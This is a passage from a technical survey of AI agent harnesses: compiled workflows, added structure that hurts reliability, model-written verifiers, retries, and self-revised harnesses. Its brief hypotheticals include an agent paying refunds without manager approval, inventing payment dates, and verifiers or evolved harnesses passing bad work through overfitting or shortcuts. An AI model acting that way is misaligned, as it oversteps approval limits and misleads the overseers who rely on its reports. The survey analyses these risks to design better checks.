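The SkillsBench setup also leaves a gap in enforcement, because an ordinary agent decides which compiled program to start and what information to give it. If the shop's agent never starts the refund program, its ordering of steps has no effect. The shop could prevent this by letting only the refund program reach the payment system, or by having its software start the program whenever a customer files a refund request.

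### Programs scored by their results

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, tested another compiler, ARTIC, on 488 cases from 11 kinds of work, including customer service, dangerous goods and medical referrals. A case counted as solved only if the final answer matched the benchmark's, so the results don't depend on a model's judgment of whether a run followed the rules.

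An agent can misread a procedure even when it has been given the text. In one of their examples, a patient qualifies for complex care if the risk score is high or if the patient has recently needed acute treatment. The agent may wrongly require both conditions, or it may rely on the doctor's request for a different program instead of the record of recent treatment.

ARTIC makes each step declare the information it reads and produces. For example, the step that decides on complex care receives the risk score and the treatment history, but not the doctor's request. If a step has to handle too much information or too many conditions, the compiler splits it. A Python program moves from one step to the next, and separate model calls carry out the steps.

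The table shows the average percentage of cases solved. The middle column gives results for programs that a coding agent wrote directly from the procedure, without ARTIC's checks.

| Model running the workflow | Written procedure | Program from a coding agent | ARTIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 62 | 73 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46 | 73 | 82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60 | 72 | 85 |

Consistency improved more. On the 25 medical cases, ARTIC's pass^10 was about 72%, compared with 16% for the written procedure. The shop needs this kind of reliability for refunds, although 25 cases are not many and none of the three models is among the strongest available.

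The middle column shows that a program's accuracy depends on how well the procedure was translated into code, since a program with a bad rule makes the same mistake every time. Some of the coding agent's programs decided cases by looking for keywords. This worked where the rules were simple, and these programs solved every case in the patient-intake task. On the medical cases that required choosing between care programs, they solved only 8% to 12%, far fewer than an agent reading the procedure did.

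Xu and colleagues therefore have ARTIC test its own translation. It generates cases that differ in one condition, such as who sent a referral, and has a model work through each case twice, once with the written procedure and once with the compiled one. In one test, the results differed for a referral from someone who wasn't entitled to make one, because the compiled version checked that a referral existed but not who had sent it. Without ARTIC's checks on the translation, performance was 16 percentage points lower. These checks also rely on a model, so they can miss an error if the model misreads a sentence the same way both times.

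Compilation helped much less where the procedure requires judgment. In one task, the agent must decide whether a mismatch between a business's name and its website is a typing error or a sign that the company is fake. ARTIC can supply the right documents for that step, but the answer still depends on the model. In warehouse inspection, Qwen solved 80% of the cases with the written procedure but only 50% with the compiled one. All three models scored exactly 50% there with ARTIC, which suggests that the program had hard-coded a decision that Qwen would otherwise have made correctly.

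### Compiling from runs that worked

SIGIL and ARTIC start from a written procedure, which may omit where a file is, what a tool returns or how a date must be formatted. *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a compiler has to guess such details, by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 compile SkillsBench skills using only the skill and the request. On 32 of 84 tasks, a program failed with an error, and the model had to recover by using the skill directly. On 10 others, a program returned a wrong answer without any error, a failure as hard to notice as a skipped check. Nine of those 10 runs scored zero.

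Their alternative, SkillCache, lets the agent do the task once in the ordinary way and then compiles the recorded run, turning the mechanical parts into programs and keeping the judgments as written steps for the model. Before the result is reused, software reruns the programs in a fresh copy of the environment. With the same requests, the compiled versions used 81% fewer tokens with Sonnet 4.6 and 74% fewer with Claude Opus 4.8, and success hardly changed for either model. When three open-weight models used what Opus had compiled, their average scores rose by 0.16 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which brought them close to Opus's own.

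SkillCache does more to save work than to enforce rules. The model decides whether a stored program suits the request, and if a program fails, the model carries out that step itself. This fallback makes sense for converting a file, but if the failed step were looking up a vendor agreement, the shop or hospital would want the whole run to stop.

Three of Sonnet's compiled skills hard-coded values from the original request in the recorded run, such as a parameter that should change with each request, so they gave wrong answers when new requests used different values. The replay did not expose this because it used the original values, much as two different programs could reproduce the same four moves on the game board.

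Recording more runs helps to separate the parts of a procedure that are fixed from those that vary. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, compiled three simple kinds of request into programs, one of which was to move a phone alarm and switch off the others. The alarm program handled 4 of 10 new requests when compiled from one recorded run, and all 10 when compiled from three or more. The single run showed only one alarm and one direction of change, and the compiler treated both as part of the procedure.

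Their programs divide the work much as SIGIL does. An EXECUTE step runs code, a DECIDE step has a model choose from a list, and a GENERATE step lets a model write freely. DECIDE is useful because the program can reject any answer that isn't on the list, though it can't detect a wrong choice from the list. The final programs for all three kinds of request needed at most two DECIDE steps and no GENERATE steps. They solved all 30 new requests, while the agent solved 29, and their median cost was 98 times lower.

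A good compiler should sometimes refuse to compile a task. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) compiled a recurring payment request into a program that passed 15 of 21 tests. When a request needed a branch that no recorded run had taken, the program referred the case onward without acting. The compiler declined another task, involving Spotify and the to-do list service Todoist, because the recorded runs did not settle what an irreversible step should do. A refund has the same problem if past runs don't show which payment method the agent should use.

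### When compilation pays for itself

Dantanarayana and colleagues don't include the tokens used for compilation in their counts. An earlier version of their paper, which covered 33 skills, reported that compiled programs reduced token use by a factor of 2.4 to 5.95. With GPT-4o, the programs made more calls to the model, 18.36 per skill compared with 6.54. They still saved tokens because each call was smaller, as the model no longer had to read the whole procedure and history at every step.

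Other studies do include the cost. If building the program costs *C*, an ordinary agent run costs *a* and a run of the program costs *r*, the program pays for itself after

C / (a − r)

runs. For the alarm requests, García-Carrasco and colleagues spent $0.063 on the recorded runs and the compilation, and each use saved about $0.0015, so the program broke even after 41 runs. Their three programs needed between 31 and 50. SkillCache needed only 1.1 reuses with Sonnet and 1.5 with Opus, mainly because its tasks cost around a dollar each when an agent did them from scratch. ARTIC's compilations cost less than $3 on average and typically took under five minutes.

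These costs are trivial for a shop that handles hundreds of refunds a month, but the shop may never recover them on a rare request. García-Carrasco and colleagues had only 24 to 27 examples of each kind of request, and handling each example once would not have recovered the cost of any of their three programs. The shop might still compile a rare procedure if skipping a step would be expensive, since one wrong refund can cost more than the compilation.

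### Workflows written by hand

A programmer can also write the workflow directly, as companies did for routine office work long before language models. The program can call a model to handle the customer's message and use ordinary code for everything else. In the earlier version of the SIGIL paper, compiled programs followed procedures about as well as agents in which engineers had built the same procedures by hand. A compiler's main advantage is therefore likely to be that it saves labor, especially for a company with hundreds of procedures.

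A hand-written workflow is easier to change in small ways. If the shop lowers its limit from $500 to $400, a programmer only has to change one number. But someone must also update the handbook, or staff and software will follow different rules. With a compiler, the handbook can remain the single source for both. SIGIL's links to the source text would also show which steps came from the sentence that changed.

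But recompiling may change more than that sentence. When García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled the same recorded runs three times, they got different graphs each time. For one kind of request, the graphs had 20, 15 and 19 steps. All of them passed the tests, but a manager who had reviewed one version would still have to review the next. The shop should keep a set of test refunds and run it after every change, whether a person or a compiler made the change.

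Both methods still require finding out what the written procedure omits. Nakayama, Sota and colleagues (2026), in *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents*, point out that companies keep procedures short so that people can read them. The procedures leave out what experienced staff already know, such as which screen to open or what an abbreviation means, so a model that turns a procedure into a skill lacks that information. Developers often add it to the finished skill by hand and have to add it again each time the procedure changes.

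Nakayama and colleagues keep the missing knowledge in a separate file and combine it with the procedure whenever they generate the skill. On eight workflows, this raised the share of skills that did the same job as the intended ones from 12% to 58%. The separate file can be kept when the procedure is revised. *FAOPs* (2026) argues that banks, insurers and hospitals can likewise keep a procedure stored outside the weights when they change models. But even with the extra knowledge, 42% of the skills did not do the intended job, so someone who knows the work has to test the program before it handles real refunds.

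## When added structure makes an agent less reliable

ARTIC's compiled programs helped with most kinds of work but made Qwen much less accurate at warehouse inspection. Plans, extra instructions and specialized tools can also make an agent less successful. So a shop can't assume that everything it adds to its harness will make refunds more reliable.

*Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when structure helps. It divides a harness into decomposition and guidance. Decomposition splits a task into a sequence of subgoals, such as finding the order and then checking the damage. Guidance changes which actions the agent is likely to take during a subgoal. This definition includes guards as well as advice, because blocking some actions makes the others more likely.

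The theory depends on whether a run is recoverable, meaning that the agent can still reach the right answer from where it is. An agent that has looked up the wrong order can recover, but one that has sent $640 to a stranger probably can't. A run succeeds only if every stage leaves it recoverable, so

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

where pₜ is the chance that stage *t* leaves the run recoverable, given that the earlier stages did. Every extra stage adds another factor, so splitting a task further helps only if it makes the individual stages safe enough to compensate.

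### Subgoals of the right size

The theorem about decomposition compares the progress a subgoal requires with the progress the agent can control. Suppose the harness asks for an amount of progress ℓ and allows up to M steps. If one step moves the agent forward by between μ⁻ and μ⁺, then *m* steps move it by between mμ⁻ and mμ⁺. The mismatch ρ measures how far ℓ lies from the closest of these ranges:

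ρ = the smallest value, over m = 1 to M, of (distance(ℓ, [mμ⁻, mμ⁺]) − ε)₊² / 2σₘ²

Here ε is the error that the stage tolerates, σₘ is the random variation in progress after *m* steps, and the small plus sign replaces a negative number with zero. The chance of success then has an upper limit:

P(success) ≤ exp(−Σₜ [ηₜ + (ρₜ − log Mₜ)₊])

The term η is the penalty for moving from one stage to the next, which applies even when the subgoal is the right size. Allowing more steps can bring a subgoal within reach, but if it doesn't, doubling the number of steps offsets only 0.69 of the mismatch. The formula can show that a plan must do badly, but not that it will do well.

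Wang, Li and colleagues first tested this with simulated agents that had to reach a total of 100 by adding random numbers. The harness split 100 into equal subgoals, and the agent had up to four draws to land within 2 of each one. One agent drew numbers from 4 to 8, so it could reach at most 32 in four draws and would always miss a subgoal of 50. Another drew numbers from 6 to 14. With twenty subgoals of 5, it would overshoot on about 84% of its first draws. Across plans of 1 to 20 subgoals, the pass rate peaked at a different number of subgoals for each of the three agents. Extra draws helped at first, but the benefit soon leveled off.

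Real tasks don't have a scale like this. Nobody can say how many units of progress "read the customer's message" represents, so a developer has to find the right number of subgoals by testing.

The test on real tasks used 32 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. Qwen3.5-plus wrote a plan for each task at every length from one to ten steps, and GLM-5 carried the plans out. The pass rate rose as plans lengthened to six steps, then fell. But GLM-5 tried each plan only once, so chance could shift the pass rate at any length by several percentage points. Qwen3.5-plus also wrote the plans from the task descriptions alone, without seeing the files. Longer plans probably contained more guesses about those files, so they may have failed because they were wrong rather than because their steps were too small.

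### Guidance that favors the wrong paths

The theorem about guidance starts from the agent's chance of staying recoverable without help. It expresses this chance as log-odds, ω, which is the logarithm of the chance of staying recoverable divided by the chance of not doing so. Guidance then gives some paths more weight than others. The retention gap Γ compares the average weights:

Γ = log(average weight on recoverable paths / average weight on all other paths)

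With guidance, the chance of staying recoverable is

σ(ω + Γ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

An agent with an even chance of success has ω = 0. Guidance with Γ = +1 raises that chance to 0.73, and guidance with Γ = −1 lowers it to 0.27. Guidance helps only if Γ is positive, which means the guidance favors the paths from which the agent can still succeed.

This follows from the definitions, so it isn't a discovery about language models, but it usefully separates the direction of guidance from its strength. Wang, Li and colleagues also claim, though it doesn't follow from the theorem, that stronger guidance increases the size of Γ without changing its sign, and so amplifies both the benefit of good guidance and the harm of bad guidance.

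Suppose the shop tells its agent to close complaints quickly. Every recoverable run scores 1 for speed. Of the other runs, nine in ten score 0 because the agent runs out of time, and one in ten scores 3 because the agent pays without asking the manager. If an instruction of strength λ multiplies the weight of a run by e^(λ × score), a mild instruction with λ = 0.5 gives Γ = +0.20, while a strong one with λ = 2 gives Γ = −1.72. The mild instruction raises the chance of a recoverable run from 50% to 55%, and the strong one lowers it from 50% to 15%. An instruction that helps when mentioned once in the prompt may therefore do harm if it is strongly emphasized.

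In one experiment, a model analyzed a chart from its underlying plot data without seeing the picture, so the evidence didn't support every claim it might make. The prompt contained zero to ten additional rules, and a second model judged whether the answer made unsupported claims. When the rules were general requirements for a chart analysis, the share of answers with unsupported claims rose from 0.20 to nearly 0.90 as the number of rules grew. When the rules told the model to respect the limits of the data, the share stayed near 0.35 regardless of the number of rules.

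Each of these shares comes from at most 18 answers, but a rise from 0.20 to 0.90 is too large to dismiss as chance. Adding more rules about evidence didn't lower the share, although the theory predicts that well-aligned guidance should. The experiment therefore supports the warning about bad guidance better than the case for good guidance. In the shop, a rule such as "always tell the customer when the money will arrive" could have the same effect as the bad guidance, because the agent might invent a date when the bank hasn't given one.

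### Structuring only the first stages

A harness can also plan the start of a task and leave the rest to the agent, which Wang, Li and colleagues call partial harnessing. Let L be the total amount of work, *s* the amount in each structured stage and *m* the number of structured stages. The negative logarithm of the chance of success is

F(m) = m·c + κ(L − ms)

where *c* is the cost of one structured stage and κ is the risk in the work that remains. A lower F means a higher chance of success. Another structured stage is worthwhile only if it reduces κ by more than *c*.

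In an invented case, L = 10, s = 1, c = 0.1 and κ(d) = 0.01d²:

| Structured stages | F | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 45% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 47% |
| 7 | 0.79 | 45% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 37% |

The fifth stage reduces the remaining risk by 0.11, which is slightly more than its cost. The sixth reduces it by only 0.09, which is less than its cost, so the harness should stop at five. In this case, structuring the whole task works no better than leaving it unstructured.

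Now suppose a new model halves the risk of unassisted work, so κ(d) = 0.005d². With no structure, it succeeds 61% of the time. With the old ten-stage plan, it still succeeds only 37% of the time, so the shop gains nothing from the better model. This is why Wang, Li and colleagues expect stronger agents to need less structure. But a better model may also be better at following a plan. If *c* falls by half as well, five stages are best again and the chance of success is 69%. The case for removing structure depends on the model improving more at independent work than at following the plan.

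The formula also assumes that risk grows faster than the amount of unassisted work. If every unit of unassisted work carried the same risk, each structured stage would reduce risk by the same amount, and the best plan would be to structure either every stage or none.

Wang, Li and colleagues list several cases in which the rule can fail, including tasks where the agent can go too far and can't undo it. A refund is one such task, and the payment comes near the end, where a partial harness would leave the agent on its own. The shop could let the agent decide how to investigate a complaint but should still control the payment.

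In the addition task, the pass rate again rose and then fell as the harness set more of the subgoals in advance. The only evidence from real work is one Terminal-Bench task about scheduling requests to a language model. The agent completed it when given only the first three steps, but when given a detailed plan for the whole task, it kept revising intermediate decisions and never reached the final steps. This single example illustrates how a full plan can fail but can't show how often that happens.

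### Parts built for an older model

A harness can also become too elaborate because the model has improved. In a March 2026 post on long-running applications, Anthropic describes a harness that builds web applications with three agents. A planner turns a short request into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the result and reports faults. With Claude Opus 4.5, building a video-game maker this way cost more than 20 times as much as using a single agent. But the harness's version worked, while the single agent's didn't respond when the user tried to play a game.

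Some parts of Anthropic's harnesses corrected faults in particular models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early as its context filled up, so Anthropic's earlier harness periodically cleared the context and gave a fresh agent a file describing the work so far. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, so Anthropic removed the resets. The harness also made the generator work in "sprints", building one feature at a time. Anthropic removed the sprints for Opus 4.6, which still worked coherently for more than two hours.

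Anthropic explains that developers add each part of a harness because they assume the model needs help with something, and that these assumptions can go out of date. Sutton's bitter lesson would predict the same. Finding the outdated parts took Anthropic several attempts. At first it removed so much of the harness that results got worse and it couldn't tell which parts had mattered. It then removed one part at a time.

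The planner stayed because the generator built less ambitious applications without one. The evaluator became unnecessary for work that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it still found faults in harder projects. In a music program, for example, it found that the record button didn't record anything. These findings rest on one engineer's judgment of a few applications, and they are better evidence that old components waste money than that those components make the results worse.

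*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that build machine-learning models. Weaker models benefited from a hand-designed search through possible approaches. With stronger models, a plain harness that ran one continuous session did as well as the search or better. This may be because models now learn in training to recover from failed steps and decide when a result is good enough, which the search used to do.

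However, training may not replace every harness. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model that can perform each step in a harness may still be unable to represent the whole computation itself. For instance, reproducing a harness that backtracks after a failed attempt may require a larger model than carrying out its separate steps. So a developer can't conclude that a harness is unnecessary just because the model performs every part of it well.

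### Removing tools and options

Specialized tools can also hinder an agent. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* describes an internal agent that answers questions about company data by writing database queries. The agent had separate tools for tasks such as finding tables, planning queries and checking syntax. Vercel kept the tool that runs queries and replaced most of the others with a command shell, which let the agent read the data definitions directly.

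Vercel's old agent answered four of five test questions correctly, and the simpler new one answered all five. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The average time fell from 275 seconds to 77, and token use fell by about 37%. The gain in accuracy is only one question, so the savings in time and tokens are more convincing, though still based on a tiny test. Vercel says the simpler design worked only because the data definitions were already clear and well organized.

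Removing the wrong tool can reduce reliability much more. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026) compared agents on questions about software issues and proposed code changes. An agent with a database scored 100%, while one that searched the same data through a command shell scored 52.7%. The gap narrowed considerably after the testers fixed slow commands and corrected five questions. An agent with both tools was the most reliable because it queried the database and then checked the answer by searching the files. It used roughly twice as many tokens as the agent with only the database.

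*Beyond the Model* (2026) tested harness parts separately on a benchmark in which agents rebuild programs. A set of structured tools raised the score by 4.57 points with Qwen3.7-Max and by 3.54 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Subagents with specific jobs raised it by 5.91 points with Qwen3.7-Max and by 4.46 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Context compression and general-purpose subagents lowered the scores of both models. A harness with all of these parts could therefore show a small net gain even though some of them lowered the score.

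An ARC-AGI-3 contest entry called "forge" did best with its optional parts turned off, and took third place with those settings. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), these parts could generate several candidate actions, choose between them with an arbiter, and tell the model to prefer safe or reversible moves when it was unsure. ARC Prize doesn't report how much each part lowered the score, or whether the entry's guard against illegal moves was also off. The result is a good reason to test a harness with parts removed, but it doesn't show that checking moves is harmful. Earlier, GPT-5.5 also gained nothing measurable from having to maintain a program that modeled each game.

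### Thirty-five releases of one harness

A developer may not notice that a harness has become worse, because ordinary software tests don't measure how well the agent works. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. They used the same model throughout and ran each release twice on 50 bug-fixing tasks.

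The share of tasks solved averaged 30.5%, ranging from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend over time (p = 0.231). But average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones, partly because the initial prompt had grown by about 8% and the agent took 18% more turns, resending the prompt and conversation each time.

One release used 52% more tokens than the version from the day before, without solving more tasks. It had changed the search tools and the way tool results reached the model. These changes passed all of the project's more than 300 automated tests, but none of those tests ran the agent on representative coding tasks.

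The differences in success between releases are partly due to chance. The two runs of a task had the same outcome 87.7% of the time, which implies that 35 equally good releases would still differ by about 10 points from best to worst, compared with the 16 points observed. The ten-minute limit on each task may also have penalized slower releases. And because the study used one harness with one model, it can't show that harness development in general is wasted effort.

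When a shop's agent gets worse, the cause may be a change in the harness rather than the model. Many coding agents update their harness automatically or prompt users to install updates. The shop should record which harness version it uses and rerun its test refunds after each update, even if the model hasn't changed.

### Structure that steers and structure that sets requirements

Most of the structure that did harm or became unnecessary in these studies fixed how the agent worked, whether by setting the number of stages, when to start with a fresh context, or how to search for information. A requirement instead states what must be true of the run, whichever method the agent uses.

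An instruction is a requirement if the shop would object to the agent breaking it even when the result was right. "A manager must approve any total over $500 before the shop pays it" is a requirement, because the shop would object if the approval came after the payment. "Look up the order before asking for a photograph" also puts two events in order, but it is advice about how to work, because the shop wouldn't mind if the photograph arrived first.

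Anthropic's application builder made a similar division. The planner described what the application should do but left most technical details to the generator, because a mistake in those details could spread through the code. The evaluator checked whether the application met the agreed criteria, so the generator did not decide alone whether the work was finished.

In the theory of Wang, Li and colleagues, a guard gives blocked paths a weight of zero and leaves the others at one. If it blocks half of the unrecoverable paths and none of the recoverable ones, Γ is log 2, or about 0.69, and a 50% chance of success rises to 67%. A guard that blocks only unrecoverable paths can't make Γ negative. But the calculation assumes the agent chooses among the remaining paths in the same proportions as before. A real agent may instead repeat the blocked call or give up.

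Requirements can reduce the amount of work an agent completes, but the earlier tests of LEANGUARD suggest that this problem is limited. The guard clearly lowered task success only when its refusals gave no explanation, so part of the loss may come from how the harness reports a refusal.

Some of the measured loss can also come from benchmarks that check only the end state. A guard that blocks an unapproved refund lowers the score on such a benchmark, even though the shop wanted the refund blocked.

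Ben Sghaier and colleagues provide a little evidence from harness code, but too little to show that security rules are harmless. They describe security changes as low-risk, unlike changes in how the harness manages context or communicates with the model. They examined nine measures of change in ten components against three outcomes, which allows up to 270 correlations. They report five significant results in one analysis and six in another, fewer than the 13 or so that chance alone could produce in each.

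The other studies give good reason to doubt detailed plans and old corrections for model faults. But they mostly cover coding, puzzles and data questions, so they hardly test requirements like a manager's approval.

This affects which parts of a prompt a developer can safely remove. Modern Descartes' *Garbage in the Loop* (2026), an essay on coding agents, recommends occasionally deleting random parts of the system prompt and restoring them only if there is a reason. It also recommends replacing "Never do this!" with "Users dislike this!" for the latest models. This advice is reasonable for instructions that correct a model's habits, but not for the refund limit. If the shop deleted the approval rule and tested the agent only on small refunds, it would see no difference. A new model is a good reason to test whether the agent still needs a plan or a particular tool, but the approval rule should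 be removed only if the shop's policy changes.

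## What the checks themselves can get wrong

Keeping the approval rule in code helps the shop only if the code is right. A faulty check repeats its mistake on every run, as the badly translated workflows did, and staff who trust it may stop looking for errors. Whoever writes the rules and the tests is then responsible for correctness.

### Four ways for a check to fail

A rule can be wrong. If the handbook counts shipping toward the $500 limit but the programmer compares only the price of the goods, the guard will allow a refund of a $490 camera and $30 of shipping without approval every time. SIGIL can introduce the same kind of error by misreading a sentence. A wrong rule can also block good work. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had agents write verifiers, programs that accept or reject a solution to a task. For one banking task, GPT-6 Astra left a harmless lookup of the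 customer's past disputes off the verifier's list of allowed tools, although the task permitted it. The verifier rejected all nine valid solutions in the test.

A rule can also be correct but incomplete, like the refund limit that left the agent free to hand out store credit. Testing the refund limit won't reveal the gap, because every test will pass. To find it, someone has to list all the ways money or goods can leave the shop.

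Even a complete rule gives the wrong answer if the check reads false information. If a manager withdraws approval for a payment but the guard reads an hour-old copy of the database that still shows the approval, the payment goes through. Robots face this problem constantly because they have no database of the room to query. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a robot harness called Thea, in which a separate model judges from camera images whether each manipulation worked. Thea updates its record of the room only after this model confirms a success. In a test, the model mistook 2 of 30 failed actions and 4 of 30 unfinished ones for successes. After such an error, the record may show the robot holding a cup that is still on the table, and the agent will plan its next steps from that false record.

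Finally, a verifier can accept bad work. Some requirements, such as whether a reply answers the customer's question, can't be checked with a lookup, so a set of tests or a second model has to judge the result. Established tests have faults too. Yin and colleagues audited the graders of the six benchmarks they drew on, plus Terminal-Bench, and dropped 45 of 267 tasks for confirmed defects. In 35 Terminal-Bench tasks, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

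### Verifiers written by models

A shop with hundreds of procedures may want a model to write its checks. Yin and colleagues tested how well 19 models write such checks, or verifiers, on 222 tasks. They ran each finished verifier on hidden cases, which included several valid solutions to the same task, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool it.

The models' verifiers rejected 79% to 96% of the bad solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the good ones. They did worst on tasks that involve changing records, such as τ²-bench tasks, where they accepted 28% of good solutions on average. These tasks are the most similar to issuing refunds.

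For the nine models whose records Yin and colleagues analyzed in detail, at least 88% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected everything. Such verifiers also block every attack, so a low rate of successful attacks is weak evidence that a verifier is good. On the record-changing tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers let through no attacks but accepted only 23% of valid solutions.

In the cases that Yin and colleagues examined, the agents' own tests had missed these errors. Some agents tried only solutions that shared the verifier's mistaken assumption, and others never confirmed that any correct solution passed. Yin and colleagues recommend testing a verifier first on one correct solution and then on different solutions that the task also permits. A shop can do this by running a new guard over last year's refunds and having someone look at every properly handled one that the guard would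 have blocked.

### Retrying with an imperfect verifier

A verifier can stop bad work and also let the agent retry after a rejection, which may greatly improve reliability over many steps. The improvement depends on how often the verifier accepts bad work and how often it rejects good work.

Suppose each attempt at a step is right with probability *p*. The verifier accepts right work with probability *t* and wrong work with probability *f*. An attempt is right and accepted with probability *pt*, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. Otherwise the agent tries again. With unlimited retries, the verifier eventually accepts something, and the probability that it is right is

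P(right | accepted) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The table uses *p* = 0.8 and assumes that a task has 20 steps, all of which must be right.

| Right work accepted | Wrong work accepted | Accepted step is right | All 20 steps are right | Attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | No checking | 80% | 1% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 30% | 92.7% | 22% | 1.2 |
| 95% | 5% | 98.7% | 77% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 5% | 97.6% | 61% | 2.4 |

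With the verifier that accepts 30% of bad work, the agent fails nearly four in five tasks, even though that verifier seems adequate on a single step. Rejecting good work does less harm here. If a verifier rejects half of the good work, the agent needs more attempts, but the work that is accepted remains nearly as reliable.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the formula for a limited number of attempts *N*. If *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, the chance of ending with accepted, correct work is

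(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

With the verifier in the third row, three attempts give 97.5%. Further attempts can add at most 1.2 points, because the verifier sets the first factor, which is the ceiling. To get past that ceiling, the shop has to improve the agent or the verifier.

Wang, Wang and colleagues use a simpler version for Thea, with a single accuracy α for both kinds of error, so that *t* = α and *f* = 1 − α. With the judge's measured accuracy of 93%, a success rate of 80% per step and up to five attempts, their formula gives a 91% success rate for a five-step task, compared with 33% without checking. The judge's two error rates were in fact unequal, because all its measured errors were false successes. Using the measured rates for successful and failed actions in the fuller formula gives about 92%, so the simplification made little difference in this case.

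In other cases, using a single α for the verifier's accuracy can make the prediction badly wrong. Suppose one verifier accepts 99% of right work and 29% of wrong work, and another accepts 71% and 1%. Averaged over right and wrong work, both are 85% accurate, so the formula with a single α predicts a 42% chance of getting all 20 steps right with either one. When the separate rates are used, the chance is 24% with the first verifier and 93% with the second. A team that buys or builds a verifier should therefore find out both error rates.

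### Mistakes that repeat

These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and that the verifier's mistakes are independent. Both assumptions often fail. Iyengar reports that the small model Llama-3-8B solves problems on a mathematics test 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten independent tries would solve 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

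In the worst case, an agent always gets the same 20% of steps wrong, however often it retries, and always gets the other 80% right. If the verifier accepts 5% of bad work and retries are unlimited, it will eventually accept a wrong result on each of those failing steps, leaving the agent right on 80% of steps, the same as with no verifier. If the agent instead stops after three rejections and asks a person, about 97% of accepted steps are right, and staff have to handle 17% of all steps. So it's important to limit retries, even when they cost almost nothing.

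Retries can also do better than the formula predicts. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that if the judge explains why an attempt failed, the agent can adjust the next one. This is plausible when a refund is blocked with a clear error message, but less so when the agent has misunderstood the customer.

Adding more judges doesn't reliably solve the problem, because they all tend to accept the same convincing mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote can even make accepted work less reliable. Suppose each judge accepts 95% of right work. A third of wrong results look plausible, and each judge accepts those 80% of the time, while no judge accepts the rest. If 80% of the work is right before checking (*p* = 0.8), accepted work is right 93.4% of the time with one judge and 93.0%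 with a majority vote of three. The vote accepts more right work than a single judge does, but it increases the acceptance of plausible mistakes by a larger factor. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on one of the two tests examined.

Replacing rejected work can also introduce errors, because some of it was right. If π is the share of rejected answers that are wrong, *R* is the share of those wrong answers that a retry fixes, and *D* is the share of right answers that it spoils, then retrying helps only when π*R* is greater than (1 − π)*D*. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), replacing every answer a detector flagged produced 8 more correct answers out of 1,319 questions, which could easily be chance.

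For a refund, the verifier has to judge the proposal before the shop sends the money.

### Harnesses that models revise themselves

In harness evolution, developers apply the same cycle of attempting and checking to the harness itself. AutoHarness did this for a single guard, but a model can also rewrite the harness's prompts, tools and control code.

In each round of the loop, an agent uses a harness to attempt a set of practice tasks, and software scores the results. The same model or a second one then reads the failure records and edits the harness, and the agent retries the tasks with the new version. After a fixed number of rounds, the software keeps the version with the highest score. No one has to define a good harness in advance, but the practice score then acts as the verifier for every change.

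A higher practice score can come from luck rather than a better harness. Suppose twenty equally good harnesses each have a 50% chance of solving each of 100 practice tasks. Each score has a standard error of five points, so the highest scorer will look about nine points better than it is. *PACE* (2026) describes how such false improvements build up when a loop keeps reusing the same tasks to decide which changes to keep. It proposes a statistical test that limits the chance of wrongly accepting each change. The limit applies to each decision separately, so a long run can still accept some bad changes.

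The new harness may also just use more computation, for example by generating five answers and choosing the most common one, which the developer could have done with the old harness. Or the loop may have overfitted the harness to peculiarities of the practice tasks.

### Extra attempts and overfitting

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* compares the loop with repeated attempts on the same budget. It tests three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with a budget of five rounds or attempts per task. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved. In the last column, each method could use the results of the tests that also graded the tasks.

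| Method | No test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Original harness, best of five attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 |

The 82.0% overstates what a shop could expect, because a shop doesn't usually have a perfect test to pick the right attempt. The first column is the fairer comparison, and the evolved harness did no better than the original there. In a separate experiment, the loop revised the harness on 45 tasks and used 10 more to choose a version. On 34 held-out tasks, the average score was 63.2% both before and after the revisions.

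Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide each gain into parts. They give the old harness as much computation as the new one, and they make a copy of the new harness with any shortcuts they can find removed. They then calculate

extra computation = old harness with the larger budget − old harness

overfitting = new harness − new harness without shortcuts

remainder = new harness without shortcuts − old harness with the larger budget

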